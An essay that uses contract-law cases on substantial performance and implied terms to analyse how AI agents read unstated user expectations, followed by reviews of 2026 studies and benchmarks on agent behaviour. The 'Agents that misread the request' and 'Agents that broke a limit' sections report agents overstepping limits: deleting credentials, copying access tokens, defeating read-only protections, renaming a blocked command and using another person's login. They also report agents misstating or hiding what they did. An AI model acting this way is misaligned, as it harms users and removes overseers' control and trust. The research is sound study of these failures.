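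According to e-lawresources' *Arcos v Ranaason*, the buyer wanted to get out of the contract because the price of wood had fallen. This didn't trouble Atkin, who remarked that buyers are often eager to insist on their rights in a falling market. Parliament later limited the right to reject goods. Since 1995 a business buyer in Britain generally can't reject them for a defect so slight that rejection would be unreasonable, although it can still claim damages.

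Cardozo treats buildings differently because rejected goods can be returned. Arcos could sell the staves to somebody else and lose only the fall in price, but a builder can't take back plumbing from inside a customer's walls, so an owner who refuses to pay keeps the work for nothing. Anyone who orders a large house also expects a few of its thousands of details to go wrong, whereas a stave has very few details, one of which is its thickness.

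### The pool that was too shallow

When a builder earns the price less a deduction, Cardozo's starting point for the deduction was the cost of putting the work right. When that cost is "grossly and unfairly out of proportion to the good to be attained", the deduction is instead the difference in value between the work as ordered and the work as built. His example was a foundation of New Hampshire granite where the contract called for Vermont granite of the same quality. The owner's deduction would be close to nothing, as Kent's was.

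If a customer pays for something that matters only to him, a builder who ignores it has apparently caused no financial loss. The House of Lords addressed this gap in a dispute about a swimming pool.

Stephen Forsyth ordered a pool with a deep end of 7 feet 6 inches, but the builder, Ruxley Electronics, made it 6 feet 9 inches deep and sued for the unpaid balance, as The Independent's *Cost of rebuilding pool unreasonable* (1995) reported. The trial judge found that the pool was safe for diving and worth as much as the one Forsyth had ordered. The only way to deepen it was to demolish it and build another for £21,560. *Damages on Construction not as Agreed*, a case summary, puts the original price, with some extras, at only £17,797.40. The judge didn't believe that Forsyth would really rebuild the pool and awarded him £2,500 for the lost pleasure of a deeper one. The Court of Appeal raised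 this to £21,560 by two votes to one, because only a new pool would give him what he had ordered.

In *Ruxley Electronics & Construction Ltd v Forsyth* (1995), the House of Lords unanimously restored the £2,500 award. Lord Bridge thought it illogical to say that a loss had no economic measure and then to measure it by the cost of work nobody would do. Lord Jauncey used Lord Bridge's example of a house with one course of yellow bricks where the owner had specified blue. The owner still has his house and has lost only the sight of blue bricks, which is worth something.

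Lord Mustill dealt most directly with the builder who thinks his substitute is just as good. If a builder could escape liability by showing that the average onlooker saw no difference, part of his promise would be illusory. A householder may want lurid bathroom tiles that make the house less valuable, and neither the builder nor the court may replace his taste with a sensible person's. Economists call the extra value he attaches to his own preference the consumer surplus. It is hard to value in money, and Lord Lloyd thought Forsyth had been lucky to get so much. Mustill added that when a contract has a purely commercial purpose, the loss will very often be only the money the breach cost.

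In English law, a deliberate breach doesn't increase damages, which aim to compensate the customer, not to punish the builder. Cardozo's rule about the wilful transgressor instead concerns whether the builder can claim the price at all. A builder who quietly saves money by ignoring a customer's taste therefore has more to fear from losing the price than from damages.

### Cold rooms and fumes

A builder whose work falls too far short gets nothing, not even the price less a deduction. isurv's *Bolton v Mahadeva* summarises a 1972 case in which a contractor installed central heating for £560. The system didn't heat the house adequately, and its fumes made the living rooms uncomfortable. Repairs would have cost £174. The first judge awarded the contractor the price less £174, but the Court of Appeal held that he had not substantially performed and was entitled to nothing. The court considered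 both the nature of the defects and the cost of repair relative to the price, which was 31 per cent.

Twenty years earlier, a decorator who had furnished a flat for £750 left defects that cost about £56 to correct, roughly 7 per cent of the price, and he recovered the price less that sum. The percentage is relevant but not decisive. A heating system that leaves the house cold has failed at its only purpose, so the contractor might have lost even if the repair had been cheaper. The result is still harsh, because he lost the whole £560 over £174 of faults while the owner kept the boiler.

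American courts often ask the same question in reverse, as whether the breach was material, meaning serious enough to excuse the other side from paying. Section 241 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts lists five factors:

- how much of the benefit that the injured party reasonably expected it will lose;
- how far money can make up for that loss;
- how much the party in breach will forfeit;
- how likely that party is to put the fault right;
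- how far its behaviour meets the standards of good faith and fair dealing.

Kent lost almost nothing under the first factor, but the judges disagreed about the last. Cardozo treated a deliberate departure as fatal to the builder's claim, but under the Restatement, courts weigh it with the other factors.

The parties can settle some of this beforehand. Estates Gazette's *Mears Ltd v Costplan Services South East Ltd and others* reports an English appeal about rooms built smaller than the drawings showed. The court accepted that parties may agree in advance that breaking a particular clause counts as a material breach. But it found that the clause in this case defined when a reduction in room size was material, and did not make every such reduction a material breach.

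### The wrong library

Suppose the shop owner adds "Use Papa Parse" to her instruction about the export button. Papa Parse is a library of reusable code for reading and writing CSV files. The agent uses another free library, csv-stringify, instead, and the exported file is identical to the one Papa Parse would have produced. This substitution looks very much like the use of Cohoes pipe in Kent's house.

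Correction usually costs much less, though. The agent can replace one library with another in a few minutes at little cost. Suppose the owner spends £5 worth of her own time asking for the change and checking the result, and having the library she named is worth £20 to her. Correction is then clearly worthwhile, and the agent cannot object that it would mean demolishing walls. Cardozo noted that some exposed sections of pipe might have been replaced "at moderate expense", and nearly all the code an agent has just delivered is as easy to reach as those sections.

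Most of Cardozo's reason for leniency therefore disappears. An agent doesn't lose months of labour when the user rejects its work, and the user doesn't keep a house without paying for it. The perfect tender rule fits a small, new piece of code better, and a user who asks for Papa Parse should get it even if she can't explain why. Using a different library is also a less serious mistake when the code is easy to redo, because a prompt correction after she points it out leaves her almost where she would have been.

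If six other features come to depend on csv-stringify over the next year, replacing it might cost £300 in testing. On the reasoning in *Ruxley*, the owner then shouldn't insist on a £300 correction to satisfy a preference worth £20 to her, and the fair remedy is £20. Even cheap rework takes the owner's attention, and an agent that needs four corrections for every request saves her little time.

What she loses depends on why she named the library. If she copied the name from a web page without caring about it, she loses nothing. If her part-time programmer knows Papa Parse and uses it in the shop's other exports, he now has to learn a second library and keep both updated, a small recurring burden that no test of the file would reveal. If her company's lawyers or security reviewers have approved only Papa Parse, the identical output doesn't help her, much as identical ingredients wouldn't help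 a hospital that received an unapproved drug.

The agent seldom knows which of these is true. It can look for clues, such as other exports in the project or a list of approved libraries in the repository instruction file. If it finds none, it should assume she had a reason, because people rarely name a library at random and following the instruction takes no extra work. Mustill's point about tiles applies to preferences that the customer never explains. If the letter matters a great deal to her, she can say so, as Cardozo and the court in *Mears* allowed, for example by writing "Do not add any other library without asking."

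Disclosure matters partly because Cardozo excluded wilful transgressors from his rule. The subcontractor on Kent's house forgot to name a maker when he ordered pipe, and an agent may similarly lose track of an instruction during a long task. But an agent that considers Papa Parse and chooses csv-stringify because it seems neater has departed from the instruction on purpose. If it doesn't disclose the change, it is in the position of the wilful transgressor, however good the file is, and the owner has reason to wonder which other instructions it has treated as suggestions.

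Disclosure also keeps correction cheap. Kent found out about the substitution when the pipes were already behind plaster. If the agent ends its work with "I used csv-stringify instead of Papa Parse", the owner can have it changed that afternoon for £5. If she discovers the change a year later, fixing it costs £300, and most of the extra cost is due to the agent's silence. Telling her before starting is better still, particularly if the agent has a good reason for the change, such as a known security fault in the version the shop uses.

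Small departures from an instruction can matter more in software than in timber. A barrel maker can use a stave that is a sixteenth of an inch too thick, but a program that requires a column called "order_number" may reject a file in which the agent has called it "order_no", a difference a person would hardly notice. Before treating a change as trivial because the words mean the same thing, an agent has to consider whether a person or a program will read them.

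## When should nothing be read into silence?

Agents also go wrong by doing things the user didn't ask for. A user who asks for an export button may get a redesigned orders page and an email to her accountant as well. Judges face a similar temptation when a contract has a gap, because they can usually think of a sensible clause to fill it. English judges imply a term only if it passes strict tests, and many sensible clauses fail them.

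### Five conditions and a bystander

In 1964 a council in the Australian state of Victoria agreed with a BP company on the property rates that a new oil refinery would pay for the next 40 years. BP later reorganised its Australian business and moved the refinery to a sister company. The council then charged more than $150,000 instead of $50,000 because it thought the agreement had ended when the original company left. The agreement did not cover reorganisations, but the Supreme Court of Victoria read in a term that supported the council.

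*BP Refinery v Shire of Hastings* reached the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, in 1977. Lord Simon listed five conditions for implying a term in fact:

- The term is reasonable and fair to both sides.
- The contract needs it for business efficacy, so a court adds nothing to a contract that works without it.
- It is so obvious that it goes without saying.
- Someone can express it clearly.
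- It contradicts nothing that the parties expressly agreed.

The Privy Council rejected the Victorian court's term by three votes to two and implied one that let BP transfer the agreement within its own group. The majority thought this term went without saying, although the Australian judges had missed it and the other two Privy Council judges disagreed. Someone who feels sure that a term is obvious may therefore be wrong.

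The best-known test of obviousness comes from *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939). Shirlaw had a ten-year contract as managing director, a job that only a director could hold. New owners changed the company's constitution and removed him from the board, so he lost the job. Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an officious bystander who interrupts the negotiations to suggest a clause against such a removal. If both sides would "testily suppress him with a common 'Oh, of course!'", the clause is already part of the contract. He was satisfied that both sides would have reacted this way, and Shirlaw won £12,000. The tenants in *Irwin* would have failed this test, which is why they needed a term implied in law.

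### Fair is not enough

Many people would call the refund that the tenant wanted in *Marks and Spencer* fair. Under the lease that the court used as its example, the refund was roughly £150,000, and the tenant had already paid its landlord £919,800 plus VAT for the right to leave early.

Marks and Spencer's best argument for a rent refund was about timing. If it had paid the £919,800 before the December rent fell due, everyone would have known that the lease was ending, and it would have owed only part of the quarter's rent. It saw no sense in losing the money because it had paid in January instead. In *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015), the UK Supreme Court replied that an anomaly does not make a contract unworkable or absurd. English law had long refused to divide rent paid in advance by the day, and professionals had drafted a full lease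 for these parties. The lease did provide for repaying part of the service charge, so the drafters evidently knew how to write a refund clause.

The court held that a term must be necessary for business efficacy or so obvious that it goes without saying. It is not enough that the term seems fair or that the parties would have agreed to it if asked. According to the case digest *Marks and Spencer Plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company*, Lord Neuberger added to Lord Simon's list that necessity and obviousness are alternatives, though he suspected that a term would rarely pass only one of these tests. Necessity need not be absolute, and a judge can ask whether the contract would lack "commercial or practical coherence" without the term. A judge who imagines a bystander asking the parties about the term must word the question with great care, and must consider how reasonable people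 in the parties' position would answer, rather than how the actual parties would.

These conditions suit a detailed lease better than a typed request. The Australian judge Deane warned against applying Lord Simon's list too rigidly to informal agreements that the parties never tried to write down in full. The shop owner's eleven-word request leaves far more unsaid than a lease does, so an agent can infer more from it. If she had written three pages about the export, any omission would more likely be deliberate.

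### The directors nobody could remove

Lord Hoffmann's rival view comes from a dispute over a telephone company in Belize. The government sold shares in the company but created a special share to keep some control. Anyone who held this share and at least 37.5 per cent of the company could appoint two of its eight directors, and nobody else could remove those two. In 2004 Belize Telecom bought the special share and enough other shares to appoint the two directors, and did so. It then defaulted on the loan that had financed the purchase, and the government took back many of the shares. Belize Telecom still had the special share but now held less than 37.5 per cent, so nobody could remove the two directors.

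Belize's Court of Appeal refused to read extra words into the company's constitution, but in the Privy Council's *Attorney General of Belize & Ors v Belize Telecom Ltd & Anor* (2009), Hoffmann held that the directors had lost their seats when the shareholding behind them fell, because the whole scheme matched control of the board to ownership. He shared stricter judges' starting point that a court can't improve a contract, and that if the parties didn't provide for an event, the usual inference is that "nothing is to happen" and any loss "lies where it falls". But he treated necessity and obviousness as ways of asking a single question about what the document means, rather than as separate tests.

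Hoffmann's criticism of the bystander test is persuasive for complicated documents. If someone had asked the founders about a special shareholder who drops below 37.5 per cent, they might well have replied "Could you please explain that again?" Hoffmann thought their confusion irrelevant, because a term can be the only one that fits the rest of the document without being immediately obvious. McLauchlan, in *Construction and Implication*, argues that Hoffmann's approach simplified the law and made it conceptually sounder. McCunn thinks that the Supreme Court's return to the traditional tests risks making the law incoherent. But Hooley, in *Implied Terms After Belize Telecom*, observed that judges still seemed to struggle to apply the decision five years later.

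Neuberger's reasonable people, who would take time to understand the question, remove much of the difficulty with the bystander. The remaining difference between the tests is one of emphasis. An agent that asks only what the instruction "really means" can justify almost any helpful addition as part of the meaning. Additions are harder to justify when the agent must ask whether the task needs them, so the stricter tests are the better model for agents.

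### A fee for £6.5 million

Sometimes the parties provide for one event and say nothing about a similar one. Barton had lost £1.2 million in deposits and expenses in two failed attempts to buy Nash House, a commercial property in London. The owner, Foxpace, then orally agreed to pay him £1.2 million if he introduced a buyer who paid £6.5 million. He found a buyer at that price, but the property turned out to be in an area reserved for the HS2 railway, and the price fell to £6 million. Foxpace refused to pay him anything.

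In *Barton and others v Morris and another in place of Gwyn Jones* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled three to two for Foxpace. Lady Rose, for the majority, held that the parties had agreed when Barton would earn a fee, and that a fee for a sale at a lower price would contradict this. She reasoned that the contract worked without such a term, that it was not obvious what smaller fee the parties would have chosen, and that Barton had accepted the risk of getting nothing. Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows would have given him £435,000, the trial judge's estimate of a reasonable fee, under a term implied in law. In their view, the agreement settled only when he would earn £1.2 million, not his fee for a sale at a lower price.

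Davies (2023), in *Implied Terms and Commission Agreements*, prefers the dissent and notes that five of the nine judges who heard the case would have paid Barton. He relies on *Firth v Hylane* (1959), in which a seller promised £1,000 if a property sold for £35,000. It sold for £31,000, and the seller still had to pay a reasonable sum. Foxpace offered Barton £400,000 as a "goodwill gesture", which suggests that it had expected to pay something. Davies also explains that the type of implied term determines who has the burden of proof. Barton had to prove that a term implied in fact was necessary, but if agreements of this kind normally include a reasonable fee, Foxpace had to show that the parties had excluded it.

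The dissent has the better case. The trial judge found that the parties never considered a lower price, so their silence wasn't a decision. They also took the £1.2 million figure from Barton's past losses and not from the odds of a sale, which counts against the majority's idea of a gamble. That idea isn't absurd, though, since a 36 per cent chance of £1.2 million is worth about as much as a certain £435,000.

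An agent can face the same puzzle. Suppose the owner writes, "Email the file to our accountant once it has all 4,000 orders", and 60 old orders won't export. She may have meant that the accountant should get only the full file, or she may never have thought about a partial one. The agent should treat her condition as a limit and not send the file, because it can still ask her and can't take back an email. Foxpace and Barton were arguing about money after the sale, when it was too late to settle the point.

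### Three questions before adding something

Under these tests, an agent may do something nobody asked for only if the task would be impossible or pointless without it, or if the user would say "of course" when someone described it to her. The action also must not contradict an instruction.

A requirement to put quotation marks around addresses that contain commas easily passes the test for an implied term. The columns don't line up without them, the owner would be surprised to be asked, and no instruction forbids them.

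The agent could also fix the columns by deleting the commas from every address in the shop's database. The export would then open properly, but the task doesn't need this change, because quotation marks solve the problem. The owner might say yes to "Shall I tidy up the addresses?" but would not say yes to the more honest question, "Shall I permanently change 4,000 customer records, which the courier's labels also use?"

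Emailing the finished file to the accountant fails too, even though the owner may well intend to do it herself that afternoon. The button works without the email. At most, she would have agreed if the agent had suggested it, and under Marks and Spencer that is not enough. The file also contains her customers' addresses, and she may want to check it before it is sent.

An addition can be obvious without being necessary. The export works whatever the file is called, but she would say "of course" to a name with the date in it. The agent has to check that strangers can't download the file whether or not the check is necessary or obvious, because that duty, like the one in *Irwin*, comes with the kind of work. If the agent can't finish the task without breaking an instruction, it has to go back to her, because necessity doesn't override the instruction.

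### Restraints and permissions

An agent should need stronger grounds to read a permission into silence than to read in a restraint. A permission lets the agent do something, such as write to the accountant in the shop's name, and a restraint forbids something, such as leaving customers' addresses open to strangers.

One reason not to infer permission from silence is that the mistake can be hard to undo. An agent that wrongly infers a restraint leaves something undone, and the owner can lift the restraint with a sentence, but an agent that wrongly infers a permission has already acted, perhaps irreversibly and perhaps harming her customers, who were never asked. Another reason is that she can describe the few things she wants done but could never list everything she doesn't want done. If silence gave permission, she would be authorising every act she hadn't thought to forbid. The agent also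 has a kind of interest in finding permission, because permission usually removes an obstacle to finishing the task, which is what its training rewarded.

Agents need some inferred permissions, though. To add the button, the agent must read the table of orders and create a new file, and agency law recognises implied authority for such steps. An agent that asked about each one would be useless. The permission should cover only the steps the task needs and the parts of the system it concerns. When a lock, a refused password or a written rule blocks a step, someone has probably thought about the point, and the agent shouldn't infer permission to get past it.

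### Agents that misread the request

Recent tests show agents inferring too much permission from ordinary requests. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 runs of four coding agents, with several models, on 500 harmless tasks. In one task, the user casually asked the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files.

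Agents overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the model, in the three products that tend to carry on without asking. In OpenHands, which stops to ask, the range was 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1 per cent inside OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, but the researchers left out its runs that timed out, which inflates its completion rate. A person rechecked 50 runs and disagreed with about a quarter of the automatic findings of overreach, all in one type of scenario, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

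The researchers also gave Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one had a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. With the model GLM-4.6, deleting that paragraph raised the rate of overreach from 0 to 17.1 per cent. Most of these agents could respect a boundary they were given but were poor at inferring one. In the larger set of tasks, which varied other features at the same time, the same model's rate differed by only 2.6 percentage points, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

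Agents also sometimes treat questions as orders. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions off partway through and had another model play the user from there. In one test, the simulated user only asked questions, such as "why is this slow?" Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, changed files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, compared with 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. DeepSeek answered one question about feasibility by reporting that it had already made the change. A human checker agreed with the automatic verdict in only 7 of 10 sampled cases. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or notes, which still counted under the stated rule.

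The bystander test explains why this is overreach even when the edit is good. Someone who asks why the export is slow might be deciding whether to replace it, so she wouldn't necessarily say "of course" to a rewrite. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a collection of 44 real cases, also counts harmless additions as overreach, such as an agent reacting to its own pull request (a proposed change to a shared project). Lim and Neo found little severe overreach overall. Sessions averaged about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and roughly seven in ten got the lowest score.

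The developers report similar cases from their own use. Lim and Neo quote an OpenAI system card, the safety report published with a new model. It describes how GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens, which work like passwords, to another machine to restart a stalled job. The user had only asked it to keep the job alive, and OpenAI classed the copying as going beyond the user's authorisation. The model seems to have read a permission into the request, as the tidying agent did.

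### Agents that broke a limit

Lim and Neo also tested what agents do when a task requires changing a read-only file. In 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, depending on the model, the agent got round the restriction, for example by changing the file's permissions. With no written rule, an agent could mistake the restriction for a fault, so many of these cases may be misreadings. But in one session Terra recognised that a setting was protective, removed it, and never told the user.

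The researchers then repeated the test with a rule in the repository instruction file that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek stopped doing either entirely. Kimi still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and concluded that it needed to "work around it". In another, it changed the file's permissions, reread the rule, and left the file's contents unchanged. These sessions broke an express limit, as did the 3.9 per cent of Qu and colleagues' paired runs in which Sonnet 4.6 overstepped a scope stated in the prompt.

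Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a case in which a security program blocked the command "git", which manages versions of code, and the model renamed the command to get past the block. Anthropic called such attempts rare. A technical block isn't a written instruction, but disguising the command is strong evidence that the model understood it wasn't supposed to run it.

In 1 to 6 of 100 sessions in Lim and Neo's tests, agents used a colleague's login after their own had failed. This broke no written rule, but DeepSeek wrote "switching accounts might be risky" just before it switched. The user couldn't have given an agent permission to act as someone else, so the user's silence can't be read as permission.

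In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after internal tests revealed this problem. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done. It tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not publicly identify. Without published cases, nobody outside the company can tell how often the model misread its task and how often it crossed a limit that someone had set.

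The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the job is done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain said that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope and still have it push through obstacles. That is partly because a bug in the code and a lock on a file both look like obstacles to an agent, but it should remove only the bug. If the agent also misreports its work, the problem gets worse, because the owner can't object to an email she doesn't know it sent.

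## How well do AI models infer what was left unsaid?

The law's tests for unstated expectations are useful for AI agents only if the agents can infer what users left unsaid. Early studies of this ability seem to conflict. In one experiment, models predicted the content of missing contract clauses far better than lawyers did. In another, the best of 16 models met all of a user's unstated requirements in fewer than half of the tasks.

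### The missing clause

Nobody can check a judge's answer to most disputes about contract gaps, because the parties never wrote the missing term down. To avoid this problem, Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real contracts, hid a clause the parties had agreed, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document.

The study began with three contracts from paywalled American court files, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. For each contract, the researchers wrote a dispute that the hidden clause would settle. In the first, a rapper slipped and fell shortly before a concert and had to cancel. The clause still gave his booking agency its commission unless the agency's gross negligence had caused the cancellation. In the second, an injured worker hired a law firm for a share of whatever he won, then accepted $60,000 from his employer without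 consulting the firm. The clause made him owe the firm its full share. In the third, a tea company told its supplier to expect an order for about 110,000 extra bottles and later refused to take them. The clause let the supplier charge for stock it had made because of a forecast.

Readers chose from four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 per cent on average. The 465 members of the public scored 55 per cent, and 77 law students did slightly better. The 48 lawyers and judges, with a median of 18.5 years in practice, scored 59 per cent. Six AI models, which each took the test 20 times, averaged 88.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes, and the weakest model, GLM 5.1, scored 70 per cent.

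The differences between the human groups were not statistically significant. The lawyers did better than the others on the concert and the law firm's fee but worse on the bottles. Most of the lawyers who got the bottles wrong assumed that the tea company would owe money only for signed purchase orders. That arrangement is sensible and very likely usual, but these parties had agreed on something else.

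The comparison probably makes the models look better than they are. The members of the public were paid about $12 an hour to read a long contract in an online survey, so the gap may partly reflect differences in patience. The visible text also contained strong hints. The concert agreement stated elsewhere that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission, though it didn't mention gross negligence or how much of the commission was due. Finding that sentence depends more on careful reading than on insight into what the parties wanted.

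Arbel and Hoffman then asked about the limits of each hidden clause, for example what would make the agency lose its commission. About 26 per cent of the human readers got both questions right, compared with 54 per cent for the models and 6 per cent for guessing. No model got both questions about the bottles right. In 84 runs a model correctly predicted that the supplier could charge for them but then picked the wrong rule for the price. In 81 of those runs it chose the contract price, which appears prominently in the contract's first section. People did much better on the price question. An agent would make a similar mistake if it correctly inferred that the accountant's file must show refunds but put a refund in the wrong year.

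### Reading the deal or reciting the market

Contracts of the same kind resemble each other, so a model could score well by stating what such contracts usually say. To test how much this explained the scores, Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only each contract's title, and separately rewrote the contracts to favour the other side. They also repeated the original test on 119 commercial contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator, nearly all in 2025 and 2026.

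| What the models had to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden clauses in the three original contracts | 88% |
| The same, with only the contract's title | 68% |
| The same, with the contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| Hidden clauses in 119 recent contracts | 87% |
| Those of the 119 that followed the market or legal norm | 93.6% |
| Those of the 119 that departed from the norm | 59.8% |

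Given only a title, the models were as accurate as before on the law firm's fee and the bottles, but fell almost to chance on the concert. They could apparently infer the usual terms of a fee agreement from its title and needed the text only for the less typical booking contract. When the researchers reversed the contracts, the models' predictions shifted too little. Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate" and estimate that about two-thirds of their success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the particular contract.

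The split among the 119 contracts is the clearest evidence of the pull of the market norm. The scores imply that only 22 of the clauses departed from the norm, and that those clauses produced 53 of the 90 wrong answers. The 93.6 per cent score on conventional clauses is weak evidence of how well the models read, since a model that recited the norm without opening the contract could do almost as well. The 59.8 per cent score on unconventional clauses is better evidence that the models often noticed what was unusual about a deal, because a model that only recited the norm would score close to zero there. In the other 40 per cent of cases, though, the models gave the parties a term they had not agreed to.

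Arbel and Hoffman treat this split as only suggestive, because a model sorted the clauses into conventional and unconventional ones. If that model labelled clauses unconventional when it found them surprising, the unconventional group would tend to contain the clauses that are harder to infer. The scores by type of contract show a similar pattern and don't depend on that sorting. The models recovered 98 per cent of the hidden clauses in promissory notes, which are highly standardised, and 61 per cent of those in indemnification agreements, which parties negotiate more individually.

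In effect, a model fills a gap with a majoritarian default, the choice most users would want. This fails the 20 shop owners in 100 who wanted cancelled orders left out, even when something in their project shows that preference. A court would give such evidence more weight than trade usage.

Using a second model to check the first is a weak safeguard, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. All six gave wrong answers on the same five contracts, including a licence that let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. On two of the five, they all chose the same wrong answer.

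Arbel and Hoffman also asked models a yes-or-no question about who should win, using 145 newly filed contracts. Models often answered correctly from a description of the dispute alone. On the disputes that other models mostly got wrong without the contract, providing it raised accuracy from 26 to 49 per cent. Arbel and Hoffman take this as evidence that the models learn from the text. But random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the contract may only have made the models less likely to give the usual answer, without helping them find the right one.

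These hidden clauses weren't true gaps, because the parties had thought of each point and written a term for it. Arbel and Hoffman aren't sure whether terms that nobody wrote would be easier or harder to predict. They propose that litigants offer a model's prediction as evidence, which the other side can contest and a judge can weigh. They also propose that parties name the model in their contract, so that nobody can pick a favourable one later.

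### A phone full of hidden requirements

The readers of those contracts knew that a clause was missing and where it belonged. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested agents that had no such help. The two researchers, who work at the data company Labelbox, wrote 205 scenarios in which a user asks for something simple on an iPhone. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulated the phone. The agent could look at settings and apps and change them, in up to 50 steps, but it couldn't ask the user anything. Each scenario had requirements that the user never mentioned, of four kinds:

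- Unstated goals (70 scenarios): someone who turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want emergency contacts to get through.
- Catastrophic risk (56): a request to delete old documents doesn't cover active projects or files without a backup.
- Privacy and security (46): before forwarding a project's emails to a new vendor, the agent should take out internal comments on pricing.
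- Accessibility (33): a user with impaired vision who wants to set up video calls needs larger text as well as a working call.

An agent passed a scenario only if it met every requirement, typically three to five. GPT-5.2-pro did best, passing 48.3 per cent of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5 per cent, and the smallest model passed 4.9 per cent.

The researchers selected for difficulty, so these figures don't estimate how often agents disappoint people in ordinary use. One model drafted each scenario and another attempted it. The first model made the scenario harder after each success, until an attempt failed or the process reached its limit. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed.

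An example with invented numbers shows how much such a filter can raise failure rates. Suppose five models each fail 5 per cent of ordinary requests, independently of one another. On about 23 per cent of requests, at least one model will fail. If researchers keep only those requests, each model will fail about 22 per cent of them. The filter also discards scenarios that every model fails, which lowers failure rates, but the 48.3 per cent is best read as a score on hard cases. It is still useful for comparing models and finding out why they fail.

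The researchers examined 156 runs in which an agent met some of the requirements and could have discovered the rest. Some agents acted without first checking for relevant information, such as a conflict in the calendar. Others switched on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary. Letting models reason for longer raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 1.5 percentage points and did not raise the others'. This suggests that the agents would have gained more from checking their environment than from further reasoning.

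Some of the requirements go beyond what a court would imply. Two independent experts had to agree that each scenario rested on shared expectations, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that the scenarios reflect their own perspective. A user who asks for help with a video call might welcome larger text, but under *Marks and Spencer* that isn't enough to imply a term. She may already have chosen her text size. An agent trained to pass this test could learn to make the uninvited changes that Qu and colleagues counted as overreach.

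### The judge's position and the builder's

The 88 per cent and the 48.3 per cent measure different things, and part of the gap comes from the scoring. A model that is right 88 per cent of the time on each of four independent points will be right on all four only about 60 per cent of the time. The models' score on the contracts fell to 54 per cent when they had to answer two questions correctly. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7 per cent of the phone requirements in an average scenario, which is a fairer comparison with the 88 per cent, although the filter for difficulty lowers this figure too.

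The bigger difference is that Arbel and Hoffman pointed out the gap to the model, described a dispute that depended on it, and offered four answers. A judge is in a similar position, because by the time a case reaches court the lawyers have found the missing term and argued about it. The wharfingers in *The Moorcock* had no one to point out the uneven riverbed before the tide went out. An agent is in the same position as the wharfingers, and has to notice that the download link is a problem before it can work out what the owner would want done about it.

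Neither study tested the same model on the same gap both ways, so this explanation remains an inference. It fits METR's findings that o3 could recognise a departure from the user's intention when asked, but had planned it anyway. The explanation also suggests an easy precaution, having the agent list what the instruction leaves open before it starts work. The list would probably include the comma in the address and the link that works without signing in.

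### Shopping for somebody else

Agents can have difficulty inferring unstated requirements even when they are told to look for them. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested agents with simulated shoppers on 662 tasks drawn from real Amazon products. The agent had to recommend one product that met about ten requirements. The shopper's message contained most of them, some only implicitly. Others were in a saved profile, and a few emerged only if the agent asked about them. The agents' instructions told them to consult all three sources.

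The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, found a suitable product in 57.1 per cent of the tasks. The total number of requirements made little difference, and average accuracy was lower on tasks with eight or nine (34.8 per cent) than on tasks with 11 or more (43.4 per cent). The number of implicit requirements in the message mattered more. Average accuracy was 51.8 per cent with none or one, 36.1 per cent with two and 27.2 per cent with three or more.

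"Implicit" has a narrower meaning here than in contract law. One shopper wanted a charger with the "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which means micro-USB. The shopper stated the requirement, though in an odd way, so the agent has to interpret words rather than add a term. Real customers seldom speak this obscurely, but they often describe things they can't name, as the shop owner would if she asked for "the kind of file my accountant can open".

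The agents did worse on requirements that were not in the message. GPT-5.4 met 88.1 per cent of the requirements in the message, 69.8 per cent of those in the profile and 70.9 per cent of those it had to ask about. Nearly all the models read the profile, so a large part of the difficulty was keeping the information in mind while comparing products.

The models also differed in when they asked questions. GPT-5.4 asked in every task, almost immediately, and ran about seven searches. Opus 4.6 ran about 17 searches and rarely asked; when it did, it was typically halfway through. GPT-5.4 nearly always finished, while Opus ran out of steps or otherwise failed to recommend a product in about 15 per cent of tasks. But asking early gave GPT-5.4 little advantage on the requirements that only a question would reveal. Opus met 68.6 per cent of them, presumably because many products that suit the user's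 message also happen to meet these requirements, such as a minimum rating of 3.5 stars. The test is therefore a weaker measure of the value of a good question than it seems.

### Who brings up the missing requirement?

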